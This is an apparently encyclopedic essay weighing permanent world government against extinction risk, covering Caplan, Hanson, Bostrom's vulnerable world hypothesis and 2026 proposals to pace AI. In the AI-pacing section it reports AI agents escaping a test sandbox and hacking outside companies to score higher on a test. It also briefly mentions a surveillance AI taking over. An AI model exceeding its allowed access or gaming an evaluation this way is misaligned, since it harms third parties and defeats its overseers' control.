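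The founders might not want perfect stability. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that perhaps almost no one would choose to create an institution they could not later change. It also describes institutions that are stable except for certain kinds of change, such as changes made by democratic vote. A permanent world government of that kind would not lock in its values.

### Becoming more stable over time

A government would not need to be this secure from the beginning. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders at first expect to stay in power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people may already be able to achieve it, because AGI could arrive before their present advantages disappear. His most favorable example is the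 US Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the values might last far longer.

Long survival is much more likely if stability grows in this way. If each period is twice as long as the one before, a government would pass 1,000 years in its seventh period and half a billion years in its twenty-sixth. With a 10% chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 48% chance of completing seven periods and about a 6% chance of completing 26. With a 1% chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 77% chance of completing all 26.

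But the chance of failure per period stays the same only if the yearly risk halves each time the period doubles. The twenty-sixth period would last about 336 million years, so a 1% chance of failure during it would mean a yearly risk of about three in 100 billion. In the premodern states that Scheffer and colleagues studied, the yearly risk rose for two centuries and then stayed roughly level, even though their rulers presumably wanted to keep power as much as any future ruler would. For a world government to do better, each generation of AI would have to find and fix weaknesses that the previous one had missed, without changing the goals it was supposed to protect.

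## What would be lost under a permanent world government

A permanent world government could do harm in several ways, only some of which require a tyrant. An elected and popular government would not terrorize its citizens, but it could leave them with no other country to move to, forbid them to settle space, or destroy everyone through a single decision.

### Oppression on a world scale

A mild, democratic world government would not oppress people on a large scale as long as it stayed that way. Ilya Somin, a law professor who favors free trade and largely open borders, doubts that it would. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he imagines a world democracy with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He puts the risk over a century at 37%, but that is the chance that the government would still be democratic, and the risk is actually 63%. Somin thinks the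 yearly risk could well be above 1%, because most of the world's people have lived in a democracy only briefly or not at all.

The corrected figure strengthens his case, but the calculation leaves out recovery, and dictatorships often become democracies again. If each year a world democracy had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship and a world dictatorship had a 2% chance of ending, the world would spend about a third of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If the chance of ending were only 0.1%, the share would be about 91%. Somin, like Caplan, expects recovery to be harder without foreign armies or freer countries to bring it about. The amount of oppression may therefore depend even more on how easily a dictatorship could end than on how easily one could begin.

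Most dictatorships are not totalitarian. Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent", even if a world government existed. But he thinks the outcome would be so terrible that even a much smaller risk should worry people.

A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, plays down this danger in defending global institutions. The speaker argues that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having none, and that the worst excesses of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than living without a government in Somalia. Even if that is true, it is an argument for having governments, not for having a single world government. Focusing on the average person also obscures the millions of people Stalin killed.

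### Nowhere else to go

Somin's main objection also applies to a world democracy. People can choose a government by voting or by moving to another country, which he calls "foot voting". A single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, and many Americans cannot name the three branches of their federal government. People who move get the government they choose, so they have good reason to find out what it is like. Emigration has also allowed millions to escape corrupt or oppressive rulers. If a world government adopted bad policies, its citizens would have no other country to move to and could only try to vote it out.

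Somin adds that voters would understand the world's affairs even less well than they understand their own country's. Americans would have to judge policies for Africa and China, and vice versa. He is probably right that judging policies would be harder, but voters would not have much less incentive to do it, because one vote among a hundred million is already very unlikely to change the result.

A federalist can reply that a world government might make it easier to move. National governments enforce most of today's barriers to migration, and most people have no legal right to settle in a richer or freer country. A world federation could guarantee free movement and leave schools, most taxes and most laws to its members, so that people could choose which member to live in. Somin concedes that this is possible but doubts that it would happen, because many governments tolerate or even enforce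 barriers to movement inside their own borders. He also points out that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, and that constitutional limits often fail in a crisis. He would rather expand migration rights through national reforms and treaties.

A federation of this kind would probably give most people more choice about where to live than they have now, but nobody could move away from the federation itself. That would matter little as long as the federation did nothing except prevent war. But if it later began to persecute a religious or ethnic group, the victims would lack the protection that emigration gives people when their own government turns against them.

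### Fewer experiments

States compete for trade, investment and skilled workers, and Somin thinks this gives them a reason to adopt better policies. A country that finds a good policy gets ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, and others can learn from it. Political freedom can spread the same way. He suggests that the return of democracy to Spain and Portugal helped inspire similar changes in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. A world government would have no other states to learn from, and any policy it applied everywhere would suit some of the world's cultures badly.

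Not everyone will think this competition is good. One of Somin's examples is competition to offer low taxes. About 140 governments have endorsed a plan by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies. Many may never pass the necessary laws, but a world government could impose the tax everywhere. Somin thinks the tax would destroy more wealth than it raised. Someone who believes that tax competition mainly helps companies avoid paying for public services would count its end as a benefit of world government.

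A federation might preserve much of the world's variety. A reader of Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* suggested that a successful world government would handle threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights, and leave almost everything else to smaller units. If one unit failed, others could take over its role, whereas a highly centralized system can fail all at once.

Variety can also disappear without a world government. Hanson notes that countries increasingly have similar policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, probably because officials are reluctant to depart far from the views of their counterparts abroad. He blames strong regulation for the large rise in the cost of nuclear power. A loose federation might therefore allow more experiments than a world of separate countries whose officials all agreed, though it could not try out two world constitutions at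 once.

### Collective suicide

Hanson also fears that a world government might destroy humanity. *Will World Government Rot?* calls global governance "a single point of failure for the globe". He has compared a civilization to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when that mood is suicidal. To live for 83 years, that person needs about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood. To last for trillions of years, a civilization needs a far longer run, and under a single government one such mood could be enough to end it.

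One of Hanson's readers supposed that a world government would have to stay suicidal for a whole year to destroy itself, and that the chance of this in any given year would be 13.42 in 100,000, the suicide rate for individuals. The government would then have a 98.67% chance of surviving for a century, but only about a 26% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

Suppose there are ten independent societies, each with the same yearly risk, and each can destroy only itself. The chance that all ten would be gone after 10,000 years is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. It would be lower if survivors resettled the empty territory. But if each of the ten could destroy everyone, humanity would survive only if none of them ever did so, and the chance of that is 0.26¹⁰, or roughly one in 700,000.

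Whether many governments are safer than one therefore depends on how much damage each can do. Hanson thinks civilization would recover even from a full-scale nuclear war, so in his view no state today can destroy everyone. Future weapons, such as engineered diseases, might change that.

Several readers objected that rival armed states are the greater danger, because war is the main cause of mass death and a world government could disarm them. Another answered that a world government would itself need armed forces to enforce its orders. War usually leaves survivors, and killing everyone would take the detailed monitoring and control that a world government might have. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes, much as Hanson does, that giving a global government the power to control dangerous technology would probably increase existential risk overall.

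The reader's figure of a 26% chance of surviving for 10,000 years is only an illustration, since the suicide rate among individuals is no guide to how governments behave. It also depends on every world government facing the same risk. If half of them would never destroy themselves and the other half faced twice the reader's yearly risk, the average chance of survival would be about 53%.

Governments also have built-in delays. As another reader noted, a new mood among American voters may have to last about four years before it produces a majority in Congress. This delay would offer much less protection against a suicidal mood than it would if each year's mood were independent of the last. In that case, a mood with a 1% chance of prevailing in any year would have a one in 100 million chance of prevailing four years in a row. But public moods tend to change gradually, and institutions can pull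 them back from extremes. This makes a sudden turn to suicide unlikely, but gradual change also means that a bad mood can last for years.

History gives little reason to expect a government to seek everyone's death. Many mass suicides were committed by communities that had lost a battle and preferred death to capture, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. No suicidal cult has come close to taking over a country. Self-destructive mistakes are more common. In the 1850s, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. A minority refused to take part, and neighboring peoples did not follow the prophecy. A world government could impose a similar mistake on everyone. This risk would be lower in a democracy, where more people could object or refuse to obey, than in a dictatorship, where one person might decide on a whim.

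### A ban on settling space

Voters in a world democracy might also support a ban, because they would bear any risk from the colonists' descendants, while most of the benefits would go to people not yet born, who cannot vote.

The harm from a ban on space settlement depends heavily on how long it lasts. A thousand-year ban might only delay settlement, whereas a thousand years of tyranny would ruin the lives of some forty generations. A permanent ban would rule out the renewed competition among cultures that Hanson hopes for. Others care more about how many people could live beyond Earth. Bostrom has suggested that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, could contain 10²³ humans.

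Some of Hanson's readers question whether failing to expand into space would be a loss. One pointed out that a civilization can spread while becoming less free and humane, and that a civilization that never expands might still achieve enormous welfare. Hanson replied to a related comment that whatever people want to last must be part of an "adaptive package". This is a good reason to care about adaptation, but only as a means to other things, and it does not make a galaxy of well-adapted but miserable people better than a happy Earth.

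Free settlement might also destroy civilization. Suppose people settle a million star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a disaster that destroys civilization throughout the galaxy. The total risk would be about one in a thousand per year, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than 0.005%. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale with ten societies that can each destroy everyone.

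The possible disasters are speculative. One is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys all the matter it reaches. Nobody knows whether it is possible. The science fiction writer Charles Stross described another, in which someone builds a self-copying probe to destroy every planet that shows signs of technology. He suggested that such probes would keep the galaxy empty. Hanson disagreed in a 2015 post reprinted in *Our Future*. He expects that some of the probes would eventually switch from destroying planets to expanding rapidly, and that the others would have little chance of stopping them. The galaxy would then not stay empty, but the probes would still have killed people before the switch.

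A galactic government could prevent any one settlement from destroying the rest only if it knew every way this could happen, watched for them everywhere, and could not be overthrown. Such a government would have most of the dangers of a permanent world government and would be even harder to escape. The case for controlling settlement is therefore only as strong as the evidence that one settlement could destroy the rest, and that evidence is weak so far.

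Leaving Earth might also fail to free settlers from strong government. In a 2022 post in the same collection, Hanson imagines civilizations that expect to meet powerful neighbors in about a billion years. Out of fear, each might tax its interior heavily and send vast resources to its borders. If two equally prepared civilizations met, most of that effort might be wasted.

### Futures that nobody chooses

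Without a world government, competition may shape the future more than anyone's wishes do. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future if almost no one would have chosen it. His main historical example is farming. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers' populations grew and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it.

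Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices might remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people, or their successors, want. Digital minds that could be copied and modified might evolve to work harder and to fear underperforming. Bostrom suggested an extreme case in which they might lose conscious experience because it did not help them compete. In space, settlers who used their resources only to reproduce and claim more territory might gradually displace everyone with other goals.

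Most people now live well above subsistence, and many countries keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, which can make such outcomes seem unlikely. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. If people can get only so much wealth from a fixed amount of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push it back down to subsistence. Rapid technological change also now gives competition little time to select the best practices before conditions shift again.

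A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that give their users an advantage but make the world worse. Assadi considers two alternatives. One is strong coordination between independent groups. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. The other is a strong military advantage for defenders, which would let a society live as it liked without fear of conquest. If an evolutionary future is certain when none of these conditions holds, its probability is at least

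P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of these probabilities were 50%, the result would be 12.5%. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, and the formula leaves out the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

Assadi also leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that there is no reason to expect the most competitive way of life to be the best one. Farming gives some grounds for hope, because it eventually supported societies in which most people are far healthier and richer than the first farmers were. But that improvement took thousands of years, and competition is not guaranteed to produce another.

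Assadi notes that if a world government ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, it would have controlled only a tiny part of Earth's remaining future. To rule out an evolutionary future for good, it would have to be permanent, but permanence would also make a tyranny so dangerous. Assadi cites Caplan's warning about this danger and suggests that coordination between states may be a more promising approach.

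### Competing states as a lock-in

Some people who favor a world government argue that humanity is already locked into a world of competing states. A state that stops competing for power and resources risks conquest, and no powerful state will give up its power to a common authority. States therefore keep developing dangerous weapons and technologies even though they would all be safer if they stopped. If this is right, a world government would only replace one lock-in with another, perhaps a better one.

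The argument describes a real trap but does not show that it is permanent. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. If states could never escape their rivalry, they could not form a world government either, and campaigning for one would be pointless.

A world of separate states also leaves much more open to change than a totalitarian world government would. Laws, religions and forms of government can differ between countries and change over time. Separate states can still decide to unite later, whereas people under a permanent world government could not go back to separate states. This is a good reason to delay uniting, unless competition between states is likely to cause a catastrophe first.

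### How different moral views rank these outcomes

Almost any moral view would condemn a lasting totalitarian world government, but people are more likely to disagree about a mild one that keeps everyone on Earth. The premise that a permanent world government would destroy most of humanity's potential is therefore less secure in Hanson's argument than in Caplan's.

The total view ranks outcomes by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. On this view, a comfortable Earth whose ten billion people are never allowed to leave is worse than a freely settled region of space where competition has left 10²³ people with lives only just worth living. The settled region has ten trillion times as many people, so even a very small amount of well-being for each would outweigh the comfort of those on Earth. Someone who accepts the total view should therefore regard permanent confinement as almost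 as bad as extinction, provided that settlers would have lives worth living. If unconscious machines would take over space instead, the comfortable Earth would be better.

On the average view, where outcomes are ranked by well-being per person, the comfortable Earth is clearly better than the crowded galaxy. It is also better on many person-affecting views, where an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born lose nothing from a ban on settlement, so the main victims would be those who wanted to leave. On both kinds of view, a cruel world government would be much worse than a mild one that confined people to Earth.

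People who prioritize preventing suffering have another reason to fear expansion into space, because it could spread misery to far more people. They might think that a tyranny on Earth would be terrible but that a tyranny or brutal competition across the galaxy would be much worse. Some would prefer extinction to either.

If freedom matters for its own sake, a government that forbids peaceful people to leave wrongs them even if it treats them well, and so does a ruler whom nobody can remove. A democratic federation that banned people from settling elsewhere would be less objectionable, because its citizens could still replace their leaders and repeal the ban.

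## The trade-off between preventing catastrophe and concentrating power

A world authority that could stop every state and terrorist from using a civilization-destroying technology could probably also prevent its own removal. Some people who worry about extinction think the world may need such an authority anyway, but some who worry about tyranny think fear of extinction is one way a permanent world government might begin.

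### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn. It has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

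Nuclear weapons were a gray ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed every physics department, but scientists in other countries would have rediscovered the method. They could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. With millions of people able to build a bomb, a few hundred would probably have used one.

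Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

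- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Besides a cheap weapon, a black ball could be a technology that rewards whichever great power attacks first, or one that tempts billions of people to do a little damage each, as fossil fuels do. It could also be an experiment that goes wrong unexpectedly. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

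Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. Halting all technological development would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe itself, though he favors slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective technologies. Changing people's motives would not help much against cheap weapons. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent disaster in only about 7.5% of cases.

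The other two are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene if it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost roughly 1% of world output. Global governance would be needed to stop states from attacking each other and to force unwilling states to monitor their citizens.

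This case for surveillance and global governance is conditional on the urn containing a black ball. Bostrom considers that an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't contain one. He calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not judge whether these measures would be desirable overall. He also warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress".

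The argument also supports giving a world body only limited powers. The body would need to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and settle disputes that could devastate civilization, but it would not need to control schools or most taxes. It would not have to be democratic either. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

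Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball appears would work, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is possible, but the careful project might also give a later, panicking government a system that it could not have built in time.

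### How a world system could reduce extinction risk

Jebari and Adler think a world system of governance would reduce most of the extinction risks that researchers already discuss, so their argument does not depend on a black ball. They think it would do this by making great powers less likely to fight, reducing their rivalry in peacetime, and helping states cooperate.

| Risk | What makes it worse now | What a world system could do |
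|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Great-power wars and arms races | Make both less likely |
| Severe global warming | No country can solve the problem alone, and each hopes that others will pay | Penalize countries that do too little, compensate those that invest, and free money from military budgets |
| AI | An arms race and weak global regulation | Reduce the rivalry and agree on common rules |
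| Biological weapons | War, secret weapons programs and weak regulation | Make war less likely and regulation stronger |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Poor coordination and distrust of protective technology | Organize a response that states trust |
| Pandemics | Local conflicts, disinformation and vaccine hoarding | Reduce conflict and share vaccines and data |

Rivalry can be dangerous even without a war. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Distrust can also make a protective technology dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, because it could also be used to push an asteroid toward Earth.

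The case for world government is strongest on preventing nuclear war, because only great powers have enough weapons to threaten human survival. It is weaker where it depends on governments using savings from military spending to reduce other risks. The world spent $2.4 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, but Jebari and Adler acknowledge that there is no guarantee any savings would be used this way.

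Jebari and Adler do not estimate the total reduction, and their table includes no risks that a world system might create. Because they consider only extinction, they leave out the possibility of a permanent tyranny that kept people alive, which a broader comparison has to include. They cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years would be 84%. Suppose a world government halved the risk to one in twelve per century, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The government would then reduce the total risk only if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below about 9% per century. If it reduced the other risks only to 15%, that chance would have to be below about 2%.

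A looser system might do better in this comparison. For example, dividing control of the most destructive weapons, as Deudney proposes, could prevent nuclear war without giving any single authority the power to rule.

### Whether a global government would raise the total risk

Caplan thinks people tend to underestimate the merits of doing nothing. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he observes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth and starved. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could similarly be used to justify a world government that later turns totalitarian.

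This warning is most persuasive if the worries are exaggerated. Caplan wrote that of the catastrophes in the book he had contributed to, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who expects engineered diseases or AI to kill billions of people has much less reason to favor inaction. But fear can lead people to grant too much power even when the danger is real. Bostrom expects that if cheap nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

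Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk even if some possible inventions would devastate civilization by default. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world state that had to keep power permanently would have a reason to crush dissenters and to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich potential rivals.

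Tabarrok also expects such a state to seek dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons to deter rebels and AI to watch everyone. An AI connected to cameras and police worldwide would be in an unusually good position to take over. A world government with the power to solve a problem might still not use it. National governments have the authority to end wasteful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, but many keep them because the beneficiaries are politically powerful.

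These objections are strong against a panopticon but weaker against an inspectorate with a narrow mandate. Inspectors who looked only for enriched uranium would not need to read everyone's messages, and they would not need their own weapons if member states enforced their findings.

Tabarrok proposes faster and broader technological progress as an alternative. This could produce what he calls antidotes, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment that could make an engineered disease much less dangerous. If many people draw from the urn at once, they are more likely to have found an antidote by the time they draw the black ball.

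Drawing more balls at once helps little in a simple version of this model. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes first. If they draw ten at a time, the chance falls only to about 45%. Speed matters more if civilization can survive for a while without the antidote. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, shortening the wait for the antidote from 50 years to 25 reduces the total risk from about 40% to about 22%.

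Both calculations treat an antidote as effective as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, a terrorist might need to release a disease only once, while a vaccine would have to reach billions of people. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a further difficulty with "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin often depends on which defenses people have already built, as Tabarrok's argument requires. But some recipes might defeat every defense, and the only protection would then be to prevent the research that leads to them.

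Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree less in practice than their examples suggest. Tabarrok accepts that international monitoring has helped restrain nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could reduce risk. Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. They disagree mainly about whether such measures would ever need to become much stronger.

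### Agreement among a few major powers

Somin thinks strong states can solve global problems without a common government. In *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, he notes that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases. An agreement among them could greatly reduce emissions even if every other country ignored it. None could expect to free-ride on the others, because each is so large that the agreement would probably collapse without it.

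The major powers might still disagree about whether a problem is worth solving. Somin replies that they would have the same disagreement inside a democratic world government. He also thinks such disagreement can be useful, since it may prevent a policy that would do more harm than good.

The Cold War is a difficult case for this view. Only two superpowers had to agree, and both accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Each had reason to fear that the other would cheat, which is a different problem from free-riding. Somin's approach therefore works best when cheating is easy to detect and does not give the cheater a decisive advantage, as with power-station emissions.

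An agreement among five powers works less well against a cheap weapon that a small group could build anywhere. If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, the five powers would also have to police the countries outside the agreement, perhaps by threatening sanctions or war. This would avoid creating a world government in name, but people in the smaller countries would have to obey rules made by governments they could not vote out.

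### The long reflection

MacAskill worries that humanity will lock in its values before it has worked out which ones are good. In *What We Owe the Future*, he recommends a "long reflection", a period in which people would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what the best society is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

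Unrestricted competition might make that impossible. Cultures spread through conquest, immigration, population growth and success in new environments, none of which shows that their values are better. MacAskill expects that without restrictions, the ideologies that had the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would eventually suppress all the others. He suggests international norms or laws to prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

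Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power able to enforce a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself take over the world and freeze its values. He complains that MacAskill does not consider this danger. Hanson agrees that competition could make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster if central organizations regulated competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He credits MacAskill with more humility and thinks extra deliberation probably would not hurt, but doubts that expert debate has changed people's values much so far.

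MacAskill's population limit illustrates Hanson's point. India and China each have more than 1.4 billion people, and only an authority stronger than both could force them to accept a limit. But unregulated competition on Earth could also end with a single winner.

The choice between supervising competition and leaving it unregulated depends partly on whether the supervising authority or one of the competitors is likely to dominate the world first. If states kept growing at their historical pace, it would take more than a thousand years for any competitor to unite the world, so an authority created this century to supervise them would be the nearer danger. Unregulated competition would be more urgent if one country or company could use AI to overpower everyone else within a few years.

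### Adapting liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that humanity should rely on markets and democracy even in a future with advanced AI and space settlement. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial economies but wrongly concluded that capitalism would have to end. They say he did not foresee how growth, redistribution and other liberal policies would raise workers' incomes.

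They doubt that a long reflection would be compatible with a free society. An economy that grew by 3% a year would be about 370 times as large after 200 years. To keep the world unchanged for that long while people decided what to do, some authority would have to block even ordinary growth. If the long reflection just means continued public debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligent AI might do the reflecting in an hour, but people would then have to decide whether to obey its conclusions or merely listen to them.

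Goldstein and Salib are also less worried about lock-in. The scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* requires an institution with uncontested military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent anyone from gaining such dominance. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why people in a liberal society would agree to give up these safeguards.

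But a dominant institution might not need their agreement if an AI project gained power as quickly as Forethought imagines. A court can restrain a project only if judges learn about it in time and the police can still enforce the ruling. Liberal institutions also work mainly within countries. The American separation of powers does not restrain China's government, and there is no elected world legislature that could.

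Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes. For instance, if AIs could vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and decide an election. A country could deny the vote to AIs that merely serve an owner, cap AIs' total share of the vote, or restrict how quickly they reproduce. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them. This is a mild form of MacAskill's lock-in paradox, because even a society that values change has to make some of its rules hard to change.

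### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

The same trade-off arises in current AI policy. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible example of his hypothesis, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. The company paused its model training.

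A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasizes that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

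Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to have more direct power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the framework Anthropic published in June, which would let a government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, with an OpenAI proposal whose evaluator could not block a release. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

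Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

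Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence could be developed safely. Because the members would not trust each other, the agreement would rely heavily on verification.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Over whom | Whether the power could be withdrawn |
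|---|---|---|---|
| July open letter | Undecided | Developers of the most advanced AI | Governments could end the effort, but might keep the monitoring tools |
| Amodei's November plan | A national government | AI companies subject to its laws | Lawmakers could repeal it |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The companies, unless governments made the limits law | Companies that agreed to them | A company could leave a voluntary agreement |
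| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Its members, and possibly countries outside it | The two leading countries could probably leave; weaker ones might not be able to |

None of these proposals would create a world government. Amodei's plan would give a national government more power over companies, which could help an ambitious leader at home but would not extend that leader's authority to other countries. Altman and Brockman's limits would bind only the companies that signed, unless a government enforced them.

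A treaty among states is not a world government if its members can leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty would be a step toward world government if its officials could extend their own powers over the United States and China, and a very large step if they alone controlled the most advanced AI. They might then gain the decisive strategic advantage that the treaty was meant to deny to everyone else.

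The right to withdraw limits what a treaty can achieve. A country that leaves the nuclear treaty still faces other countries' nuclear weapons. But if AI could improve itself very quickly, a country that left a treaty limiting the pace of AI development might gain an overwhelming lead within months. The faster the treaty's supporters expect AI to progress, the more reason they have to make leaving difficult or impossible. That would also make it harder for countries to escape an institution that began to abuse its power.

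Critics have several objections to pacing. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or using regulation to serve its own interests. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies could afford inspections that might ruin a small competitor. That is a good reason to examine who benefits from the rules, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

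In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that an international ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would mostly stop companies that wanted it for power stations, while North Korea and Iran ignored it. His objection applies to almost any rule of this kind. A law that slowed only American AI companies could similarly help less careful developers abroad. A treaty that included China would reduce this problem, but its members would still need a way to deal with countries that refused to join.

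## How its likelihood compares with AI takeover

Most published estimates put the risk from AI over the rest of this century at ten or more times the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government. But the estimates cover different events over different periods, and a small risk that recurs every century could eventually add up to more than a large risk that ends. Hanson gives no probability for the mild but permanent government he fears, so the available figures for world government cover only totalitarian rule.

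### Estimates of lasting totalitarian rule

Caplan gave four conditional estimates in addition to his overall estimate of 5%. 80,000 Hours quotes all four and published two calculations of its own in 2024.

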